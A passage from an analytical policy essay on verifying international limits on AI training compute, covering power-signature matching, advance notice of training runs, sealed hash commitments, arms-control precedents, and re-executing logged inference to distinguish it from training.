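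In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much work a determined cheat could hide from a perfect power meter. They measured the energy used per operation on an A100. The lowest figure was 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers with values that took more energy to multiply. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values also changed the energy used by a factor of nearly two. The operator controls both the format and the values, and a power meter can't reveal either.

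An operator could cheat by declaring a job that could plausibly use a lot of energy, running it in a way that uses little, and using the energy saved for hidden work in a format that needs less energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, if the verifier knows the declared job is in a 16-bit format, the hidden work could be up to 1.16 times what the chip could do at its 16-bit peak over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Those 8-bit operations would still count towards MIRI's ceiling.

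This limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every unknown takes the value that best suits the cheat, which a real schedule of jobs might not achieve. But a schedule built to match the expected energy still hid at least 41% of capacity. The experiments used a single Nvidia chip, a model released in 2020, so the exact figures may not carry over to a modern cluster. The direction of the result probably will, because operators of newer chips can also choose formats and data.

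Extra information helps the verifier a great deal. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9% of capacity in the most favourable case. In the 100,000-chip example, that would still be 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 45 times MIRI's ceiling.

### Matching physical signatures

The remaining method gives up on a general figure for efficiency. The verifier looks for the physical signature of each declared job, such as the way its power draw or data traffic rises and falls over time:

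> chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches a verified job

The verifier could find out what a job's signature should look like by running the job on trusted machines of the same kind. This helps honest operators whose code is slow or repeats a lot of operations. The code will do the same on the verifier's machines, so they get credit for the hours it needs.

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether sensors can recognise what kind of job is running, which is easier than confirming that a particular job filled a particular hour. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), readings from the chips' built-in sensors distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. If the verifier misclassified 1.8% of the chip-hours in the 100,000-chip example, that would amount to 3.9 million chip-hours, or about 6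 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 45% utilisation.

Built-in sensors also leave the operator in control of the readings, so it could invent them or replay some that it recorded during a permitted job. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) therefore tested a current probe that belongs to the verifier, attached to the power supply of a single GPU. The tests produced 1,610 traces from seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of program, and 680 of them were adversarial.

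An outside probe makes readings harder to fake, but the operator can still alter the job itself. Baker and colleagues worry that someone could condense a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, freeing the remaining chip-hours for other work. They leave open whether this would work and want researchers to try it.

### False alarms or missed runs

The verifier of the 100,000-chip site could avoid its false alarm by assuming 35% utilisation instead of 45%. The honest operator's declared work would then explain every chip-hour. But a dishonest operator that secretly reached 45% could do the same declared work in 168 million chip-hours and spend the other 48 million on a hidden run of 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its account would still look complete. The lower assumption leaves the uncertainty as large as before and shifts the burden from honest operators, who risk false alarms, to the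 other states, who risk missing a hidden run.

How much error is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Erben and colleagues recommend an allowed margin of error for the EU's rules, where honest estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That may suit a regulator that can ask a company for more documents, but it would be far too loose for MIRI's ceiling, which is less than 0.4% of the declared work in the example. Heim and colleagues worry more about false accusations, and think even a 5% error rate in classifying jobs may be too high if the provider has to report suspicious customers to the government.

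Better assumptions would reduce both kinds of error. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that operators have achieved on similar jobs and clusters, instead of a large overestimate. The verifier could also help an inefficient operator reach that level, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, but expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly reach around 50% utilisation already. Still, the US government seems very unlikely to send engineers to speed up Chinese data centres. The agreement could also cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP, or ban recomputation altogether, though a ban would substantially reduce efficiency.

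Combining methods should help too. An operator that found a new algorithm and beat the assumed utilisation might also change its power pattern, so checking signatures could catch what the verifier missed by counting chip-hours. The efficiency and power methods fit together less well for training, because the verifier would assume peak efficiency in one calculation and no recomputation in the other, and peak efficiency usually involves some recomputation.

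A more direct remedy is to count operations on the hardware as they happen, so that the verifier no longer has to guess the utilisation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this because ordinary accounting might not catch deliberate misreporting. The count could come from the chip's performance counters or from a scan of the code the chip executes. The system would also have to record data that enters the cluster from outside. Otherwise an operator could do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as ordinary data, which would make the total too low.

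All of this depends on counters that the operator cannot alter. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software needed to read a chip's own sensors do not yet exist. Until they do, a verifier enforcing a ceiling as low as MIRI's would find a suspicious gap at almost every large data centre, and would have to ask honest and dishonest operators alike to explain it.

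## Is notice before a large training run worth more than an explanation afterwards?

If a verifier questions states only after it finds a gap, each state has time to prepare an answer. An agreement could instead require states to report a large training run before starting it. State A would announce that it plans to train a model of a certain size at a certain site from 1 March, and state B would compare the notice with its meter readings and satellite images for that month.

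An agreement can use both advance notice and later explanations, as MIRI's draft does. MIRI also lists advance notice of major runs among the steps the United States and China might take before they negotiate any limits, so the two countries could give notice for years with no limits in place.

### Fitting a story to the evidence

Suppose B has five measurements of the site. A true account of the work would match each one 95% of the time, with measurement error causing the mismatches. A false account written in advance might match each one only half the time. If the measurements are independent, a true account matches all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a false one with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A full match is then about 25 times as likely if A is honest. But if A writes its account after learning of the five measurements, it can make even a false account match all of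 them, and B learns almost nothing from the match. B can then test the account only against evidence that A doesn't know about, so B would want to hold some back when it asks for an explanation.

These figures are invented and probably overstate the value of a notice. A state that means to cheat can design the secret job and the cover job together, then declare the cover job months ahead. It has less control over how many people will use its chatbot in March, which chips will fail, or what an unhappy engineer will tell B. The value of a notice depends on how much of B's evidence comes from events like these.

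An explanation given after a training run can also come too late. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete about seventeen runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the five days that MIRI's draft allows for a reply. Mark Daley writes in War on the Rocks that if an agreement detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning".

Requiring notice also changes what B has to prove. If A must report every run above a certain size, an unreported run is a breach whatever the model was for. B still has to detect the run, but A can no longer defend it by saying it was for medical research.

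### What a notice gives away

A rival can infer from the date and size of a run roughly when to expect a new model and how big it will be. A series of reports could reveal more. Daley warns that even summary data might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power readings, hiring and publications, such data could indicate how fast the country can mobilise its chips. A also has to worry about what B might extract from stored reports in a few years, with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which A shares less for fear of spying, so B becomes less sure that A is complying and asks for more access.

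He thinks mutual warning is most plausible when both states expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that hopes for such a monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. The objection is weaker under MIRI's draft, because the runs it permits are well below the frontier and their timing should matter less.

Explanations leak secrets too, but only about the jobs that somebody asks about.

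### Sealed commitments

A state can commit to its account in advance without showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a fingerprint here. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Before the run, A can give the verifier the fingerprint of its plan and keep the plan to itself. If B later challenges the run, A hands over the plan and B recomputes the fingerprint. A match proves that A had written exactly that plan by the date it submitted the fingerprint.

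A short, standard form needs extra protection because B could guess what is in it. If the form gives one of 365 start dates, one of 1,000 cluster sizes and one of ten kinds of job, it has 3.65 million possible versions, and a laptop could fingerprint them all in seconds. So A adds a long random number, which it reveals only when it opens the record:

> fingerprint = hash(record + random number)

A data centre could do the same with its hourly logs. It would combine their fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until it had one fingerprint for the whole period. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so this would take twelve rounds. To open a single hour, A would reveal that hour's log and about twelve other fingerprints, while the remaining logs stayed sealed.

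Lodging a sealed record stops A from changing its story, but the record can still be false, so B has to check the contents some other way, for example by re-running the computation. A could also lodge ten different plans for the same chips and open whichever one suits B's question. To prevent this, the agreement would have to allow only one record per chip per hour and require records for the whole inventory. It would also have to treat as a breach any refusal to open a record, or any claim to have lost the random number needed to open it.

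Sealing gives B no warning, because B learns nothing until it asks. As a reasonable compromise, A could announce the site, the dates and a rough size, and seal the code and the details of the data. If A filed its sealed records every week, whether or not a run was about to start, their timing would reveal nothing about its experiments.

### Forecasts under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare planned activities before each year and report actual activities afterwards. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a state must declare its plants' planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, including amounts, periods and purposes. It must declare any later addition at least five days before the work starts and, within 90 days of the year's end, report what the plants actually did, according to the text published by FAS. The treaty text on acts.co.za,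 a South African legal site, sets the same 60-day and five-day limits for Schedule 3. For Schedule 1 facilities, the forecast is due 90 days before the year begins, according to the OPCW.

Inspectors can then compare the forecast, the report and the plant's own records. The UK government (2025) accepts that companies may find it extremely difficult to forecast a year ahead, and tells them to file an extra declaration if their activity differs substantially from the forecast. The OPCW (2025) counted 41 states with activities to declare for 2025, and 39 of them filed at least part of their forecast on time.

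There seems to be no public case of these forecasts exposing a weapons programme. They give inspectors a baseline for legitimate industry, but cover only the chemicals that the rules name. A state making Novichoks did not have to file a forecast for them until they were added to the schedules.

### Code 3.1 and the Fordow plant

Nuclear safeguards show that the usefulness of advance notice depends on which event triggers the duty to report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and a provision called Code 3.1 sets the deadline for states to tell it about a new facility. Under the 1976 version, notice was due 180 days before the facility was scheduled to receive nuclear material. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that this left the agency too little time to prepare, so in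 the early 1990s it moved the trigger to the decision to build.

Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced that it was going back to the original version because its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton replies that its parliament had not ratified the original either. The agency held that Iran could not change the arrangement alone.

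On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Iran's president called the plant "perfectly legal". Under the old rule, his claim would have been defensible, since the plant held no nuclear material and Iran did not plan to operate it until 2011.

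IAEA inspectors visited in October and found a site at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, after threats of attack on Natanz, but satellite images showed building work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The agency could find a violation without settling the date because, even by its own account, Iran had waited about two years to report the plant. The agency still had questions about what the plant was for.

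Code 3.1 made Iran's silence about Fordow a breach, but it did not lead to the plant's discovery. Several governments gave the agency extensive information on the plant's design, and Iran's letter came only days before the public announcement. The agency wrote that the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

The dispute has continued for many years since the plant was disclosed. IAEA (2025) records that in June 2024 the agency's board was still calling on Iran to apply the newer rule. On 12 June 2025 Iran announced another enrichment plant, which it said it had already built, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Chief* (2025). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did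 not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. If Iran had given notice when it decided to build the plant, inspectors would have had time to see the site before the war.

Drafters of a compute agreement have a similar choice about when to require notice. They could require it when a developer reserves the chips, when training starts, or when the total compute used so far passes a threshold. The last option would be like waiting for nuclear material to arrive before requiring notice.

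### Notice of military exercises

The Vienna Document, which most European states, the United States and Canada accept as a set of political commitments, requires notice of large military exercises so that neighbours do not mistake them for preparations for war. The 2011 version requires at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 troops or more, or with certain numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns. At 13,000 troops, states must also invite observers.

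The thresholds give states a reason to undercount. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers, while Western officials estimated that tens of thousands took part. States also don't have to report an exercise until it begins if the troops involved get no advance warning, and Russia has held many exercises of this kind. If an AI agreement made an exception for urgent or unplanned training runs, parties would probably claim it often.

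The document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity that worries it, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. Ukraine asked Russia about the forces near its border on 11 February 2022. Russia did not answer in time, and it invaded on 24 February. Its silence was informative, but Ukraine had less than two weeks to act on it.

### Notification rules for AI

Article IV of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to report the code, data, and estimated total FLOP of any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

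Another version, *Article IV*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for such a treaty. It covers runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and treats them as approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Reports stay confidential unless the agency finds a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would share information about declared runs with both governments. Sharing lets each government check for itself, but it also gives each one regular information about a rival's work.

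Either version could create a lot of paperwork. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10²² FLOP in seven hours, and 100,000 reach it in about four minutes. A large laboratory that runs many experiments would need inspectors to approve them in batches, or it would have to run far fewer.

The EU's AI Act has a looser rule for a threshold a thousand times higher. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. For a run planned months ahead, this should mean early notice. But 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in about three days, so a firm that chose the run's size on the day it started could lawfully notify the Commission eleven days after the run ended. The duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable,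 the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required companies to report planned as well as ongoing training above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. In both the American and the European schemes, companies report to a regulator that can compel them to answer, so neither shows whether rival states would exchange such notices.

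### A run that outgrows its notice

Suppose a developer reports a planned run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which should take about 23 days at 40% utilisation. Crashes force it to repeat 5% of the work, bringing the total to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That should not be treated as cheating, but Article IV calls for an estimate and sets no margin of error, so the inspectors would have to decide how much excess to accept.

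Then the developer decides the model would benefit from 25% more computing. The new total would be 1.05 × 10²⁴, which is above MIRI's ceiling, so a corrected notice would not make the run lawful. The chips would pass the declared total on day 23 and the ceiling on day 29, giving an inspector about six days to step in. On 100,000 H100s, the same interval would last 84 minutes. The safest rule would be for the software to stop at the declared total and restart only after a new approval.

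Iran's nuclear program provides a parallel. The IAEA complained that Iran had substantially changed its production of highly enriched uranium at Fordow without informing the agency in advance. In a passage quoted by the Crisis Group, the agency said this undermined its ability to adjust its safeguards there. A verifier that had set up its sensors for a declared training run would have the same difficulty if the developer changed the job without notice.

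Strict limits on overshooting would encourage developers to declare too much. If everyone declared 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP to be safe, a developer that needed only 6 × 10²³ could hide up to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of other work. To address this, the developer could also report what it actually used, as in the Convention's second declaration, which is made after the year ends. The verifier would then compare both figures with the power records.

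### A run that becomes notifiable halfway through

A university laboratory starts a training run on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. It plans to use 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take about fifteen days at 40% utilisation and would not have to be reported. On day 14 the results look good, and the laboratory decides to continue to 2 × 10²² FLOP. The run will pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP on day 18, halfway through the extended run.

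The run has already begun, so the laboratory can't report it in advance. Under the nearest provision in Scher and colleagues' text, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and halt it until the technical body approves. The laboratory could avoid a breach by pausing on day 14 and asking for approval then. A better-drafted rule would apply from the decision to extend the run, as the newer Code 3.1 applies from the decision to build.

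A dishonest laboratory could plan the longer run from the start and pretend to change its mind on day 14. Its software settings might reveal the plan. Developers often schedule the adjustments to a model's weights to shrink towards zero by the planned end of training, so a run meant to last fifteen days would have a fifteen-day schedule. If the laboratory had lodged a fingerprint of its settings on the first day, it could not swap in a different schedule later. But some developers keep the adjustments the same size until they decide to finish, so their settings would not show whether they had planned the longer run from the start.

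## Can a state show that its chips were only running finished models?

The most likely innocent explanation for busy chips is that they were running finished models to answer users' requests. If state A gave this explanation for the 48 million unexplained chip-hours at the 100,000-chip site described earlier, state B would first ask whether anyone could have wanted that much inference.

### How many tokens would fill the gap?

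Inference takes about two FLOP per token for each active weight. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and those are the active ones.) A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 45% utilisation, the missing chip-hours come to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days:

> 7.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 90 ≈ 4.3 trillion tokens a day

If the service ran at 10% utilisation, which is plausible when users expect quick replies, the same chip-hours would produce about 0.95 trillion tokens a day. A would then need less than a quarter as much demand to account for the chips.

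Either figure is believable for a company with customers worldwide. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. OpenAI said that month that its developer service handled six billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. These totals include small models that need much less computing per token, so they show that the demand exists but don't show how many chips it should occupy. Even 0.95 trillion would be hard to believe for a chatbot that few people have heard of.

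The number of tokens is hard to convert into a number of users. If a request takes 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, 4.3 trillion tokens a day is enough for 860 million requests. But an AI agent that spends hours on a programming task might use ten million tokens, so the same total would be enough for only 430,000 such tasks. A few large corporate customers could plausibly order that many.

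Business records would help narrow this down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the records that cloud firms already keep, such as chip-hours, chip types and network use, as usable for monitoring today. Their main limitation is that each firm's records cover only its own machines and leave out chips that an organisation runs for itself. B could also look for payments in accounts and tax filings. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, 4.3 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $385 million over 90 days. A free service or a government's internal one would have no such income.

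Internet traffic is a weaker check because text is compact. At two bytes per token, 4.3 trillion tokens a day is about 100 megabytes per second, which a single fast office connection could carry. An honest operator's traffic could be even lower, since much of the model's working is never sent out, and a dishonest operator could easily send meaningless data to reach the expected level.

### Recognising training from power and network patterns

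Sensors at the chips might show directly whether they were training. Training has a distinctive pattern, since the software repeatedly runs a forward pass, runs a backward pass and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so an operator also can't avoid using energy on it.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports that a classifier using five seconds of readings from a probe on one Nvidia H200 could separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but did much worse on the fourth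 until the researchers added a separate test for weight updates.

The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which relies on built-in sensors, had a similar weakness. It was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43–87% accurate on the hardest unfamiliar jobs. It also misclassified 3.06% of non-training work as training. If a verifier classified every chip at the 100,000-chip site once an hour, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms an hour even if A were honest.

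A verifier could tolerate high error rates if the errors were independent. A group of chips that set off the alarm 43% of the time would soon stand out from groups that did so 3% of the time. But a disguise that works for one minute will probably work for the next, so a long recording may add little evidence.

With the signature matching described earlier, a verifier records the declared work and looks for anything different, rather than teaching a classifier what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a probe on a single H200. The detector learned only from a small language model reading prompts and generating text, and from the chip sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary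 inference, the detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the test and served text for less than half an hour. A commercial site would also run many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of work.

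Those recordings are the main vulnerability. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if an operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to accept training, and the alarm then stays off whether or not the operator is training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the alarm goes off. The known training has to resemble what a cheating operator would run, because a damaged detector may still catch more obvious training.

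An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI programs set it off almost continuously, and so did a training job that discarded every update and so changed no model. B would learn that A's declaration was wrong but would still have to find out what the chip had been doing.

All of these tests need access to the building. From outside, B could not see the network traffic that distinguishes training, because that traffic stays on the cluster's internal network (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, similar to the draw of other industrial users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a whole site's power draw, which would need only an external meter. Its data come from a mathematical model of a data centre, so the method still needs testing on a real one.

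### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could also make large-scale training impractical on chips that A says are for inference, by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. When many groups train one model together, each works on different examples, and all of them have to exchange the resulting adjustments to the weights. Groups that serve users don't need to exchange anything, because each can run its own copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allowing very little data in or out of the group.

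Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the data rates needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group of chips would have to send and receive a full set of weight adjustments roughly every ten seconds. At two bytes per adjustment, a set is 1.34 terabytes, so each group would need on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles at most 10,000 tokens per second, so a group of 72 chips would need only 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less.

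In a test of the idea on four chips in two servers, training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. The test also included a published training method in which the servers exchange results only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts still reached 150–200 megabytes per second and were easy to spot.

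With an enforced limit, those 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send. That would seriously delay a small experiment, but better methods could shorten the delay, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard such advances as a threat to the whole approach. Their prototype also has the same weakness as built-in sensors, because the operator's own software took the measurements and the operator could easily have falsified them.

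How much protection the limit gives depends on the size of run the agreement forbids. At 40% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s would need about 48 years to perform the 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the gap, so A could not have used the missing hours for a single run that size without joining many groups. But the same group could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 228 days and its monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in just over two days. An agreement as strict as MIRI's would require much smaller groups, and a very large model might not fit in one.

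Inference sometimes exceeds the limit too, because loading a model onto the chips means sending all its weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than two days to load at one megabyte per second. The agreement would need an exception for loading, preferably through a server where the verifier can check which model is being loaded.

### Recording what goes in and out

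A bandwidth limit shows how much data crosses the boundary but not what the data contains. A network tap copies the data itself. If A says that a group of chips answered users' questions, the tapped traffic should consist of questions going in and answers coming out.

How much data a tap collects depends on where it is placed. Baker and colleagues calculate that traffic between chips or servers could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so the verifier could store only random samples of it. But by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, a tap around a whole group of 72 chips that serve text would collect about 120 gigabytes a day, which the operator could store in full for months at little cost. The operator could also keep the text private by giving the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic, as with the sealed records described earlier, and revealing the parts that the verifier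 later picks at random.

A tap at the edge of a group of chips doesn't record what happens inside the group. Using tapped data to reconstruct exactly which code a cluster ran is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Encryption between chips would make it harder, and the operator might have ways to move data that bypass the tap.

Still, a model trained in secret is of little use until someone moves or deploys it. Baker and colleagues warn that its weights could leave the site disguised as harmless output. The best defence is to require that the declared model can reproduce everything the chips sent out, which leaves little room for hidden data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system built around this combination of taps and re-execution, meant to be quick to fit to existing data centres.

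### Running the logged work again

The verifier re-executes a piece of inference by running a logged prompt through the declared model on a trusted machine and checking whether it gives the logged answer. If state A used those chips to train a model and invented the log, the logged answers should not match the declared model's, unless A also did the computing needed to produce matching ones.

An honest answer may also fail to match. Services usually pick each token partly at random, so the verifier needs the same random numbers. Rounding can also change the answer. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips round in the same way, and the order in which they add can depend on how many other users' requests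 they are handling at the time. A tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, after which the rest of the answer may be different.

Engineers have recently made a lot of progress on making language models' outputs repeatable, mostly for commercial reasons. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, now offer a mode that adds numbers in the same order however many requests the chips handle together. LLM-42 itself generates text at normal speed, then repeats the calculation in a fixed order before releasing the text, and goes back to redo the text if the results differ.

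Qin, Du and Zhang (2026), in *Vosti*, found that existing production modes could still give different results when, for example, the software split a prompt differently. They built a serving program with a mathematical proof that such changes don't affect the output, and its results were bit-for-bit identical in every variation they tested. On work that mostly generates text, it ran about as fast as vLLM's consistent mode. The guarantee applies to a fixed model and set-up, so the verifier would have to copy A's configuration.

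*DiFR* (2025) instead accepts that small differences will occur. It replays the inference with the same random numbers and looks for differences too large to have an innocent cause. It reports good results in detecting even subtle changes to how a provider runs a model, but it does not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

Exact matching is probably better for an agreement between rivals, because any tolerance for mismatches gives a dishonest operator some freedom to alter its outputs and both sides something to argue about. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exactly repeatable inference and think engineers can remove all of them with fairly simple methods.

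The verifier doesn't need to repeat much of the work. Suppose A divides its log into segments that each represent the same amount of computing, and a fraction *p* of them are false. If false segments always fail when re-run, the chance that *n* random samples catch at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 samples catch at least one with 95% probability, however long the log is. A single run at MIRI's ceiling would use about 0.37% of the 100,000-chip site's computing over 90 days, so the verifier would need about 800 samples to catch it with the same probability. If each sample were one minute of work on an eight-chip server, re-running them all would take 107 chip-hours, out of the site's 216 million over that period. The verifier would have to choose the samples after A had committed to the log, because otherwise A could prepare genuine answers for only those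 segments.

Exact matching matters so much because of false alarms. If 1% of honest segments failed because of rounding, 60 samples would include at least one failure 45% of the time. B could not treat such a failure as evidence of cheating, and if A did cheat, it could blame the resulting failure on rounding.

Finding a machine for the re-runs is both a political and a technical problem. The machine would hold A's model and the conversations of A's users, so A must trust it not to leak them, while B must trust it to give correct results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls meeting both requirements "a tall order". Cankaya proposes that each side provide machines it trusts and that the two sides compare the results, with controls on what information leaves the room.

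Even if every answer matches, this shows only that the declared model can produce the logged answers. A might have produced them with less computing than it claimed, for example by counting the same work twice, and used the spare chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting duplicate entries, inspecting the code for pointless calculations, and asking for intermediate results as well as final answers. They expect inspecting the code to be the hardest of these.

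### When inference is part of training

Even if all these checks work and A proves that its chips ran only inference, the chips may still have been helping to train a model, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference.

Generation can account for most of the compute used to train a model on its own attempts. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes roughly six. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77%. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently. If it runs at 10% utilisation and training runs at 40%, generation takes up 93% of the chip-hours.

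The developer could run inference and training in different buildings. The 48 million chip-hours at A's site would then all be inference, and training would need another 3.6 million chip-hours elsewhere, or about 1,700 chips for 90 days. A bandwidth limit might not prevent this, because the attempts are only text, which takes little bandwidth to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their mechanism may not work against reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

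If a site were secretly being used for reinforcement learning, it would usually have to keep receiving new weights, because the model that makes the attempts is updated as training goes on. A finished model's weights should stay the same, so the verifier could record a fingerprint of them at the start and check that every re-run sample matches a model with that fingerprint. Commercial services also replace their models from time to time, but not every few hours.

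Generating synthetic data would pass even this test. A finished model writes text, solves problems or produces examples, and a developer later trains a different model on the output. The first model's weights never change. At 0.95 trillion tokens a day, A's site would produce about 86 trillion tokens in 90 days, more than five times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A could open every log, match every sample and truthfully say that no training took place at the site.

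B would have to ask where the outputs went. Answers to customers leave the site in small pieces for many recipients, who are usually billed. Synthetic data goes into storage, often after a program has scored it, and the logs may show the same question thousands of times. But safety testing can look the same, since testers also ask a model the same question many times, score the answers and keep them. Even ordinary chatbot answers can become training data if someone saves them.

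The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by covering precursors as well as finished agents. A compute agreement could likewise count the FLOP spent on generating attempts or data towards the ceiling for the model that learns from them. This would close the gap in principle, but the verifier could apply the rule only after finding the later training run and tracing its data back to A's site. That run might not have started by the time of the inspection.

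## When does fine-tuning become a new training run?

If state A cannot pass off its 48 million unexplained chip-hours as inference, it could say it used them for fine-tuning. It would then be admitting to training, but of a kind that even MIRI's draft allows in modest amounts. State B would have to decide whether A had adjusted existing models or used one as the starting point for a new model.

### From adapters to continued pretraining

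The lightest common method of fine-tuning trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer adds two narrow tables of numbers beside a large table of weights and trains only the narrow ones. For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical adapter might have 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the original 67 million. Compute falls by much less, because the software still runs every example forward through the whole model and passes the errors back through it. It skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights. This cuts compute from about six FLOP per weight per token to about four, so training a small adapter can still take a lot of compute.

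Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and uses the full six FLOP per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning can also change all the weights. No technical boundary separates fine-tuning from continued pretraining, since the same code can do both.

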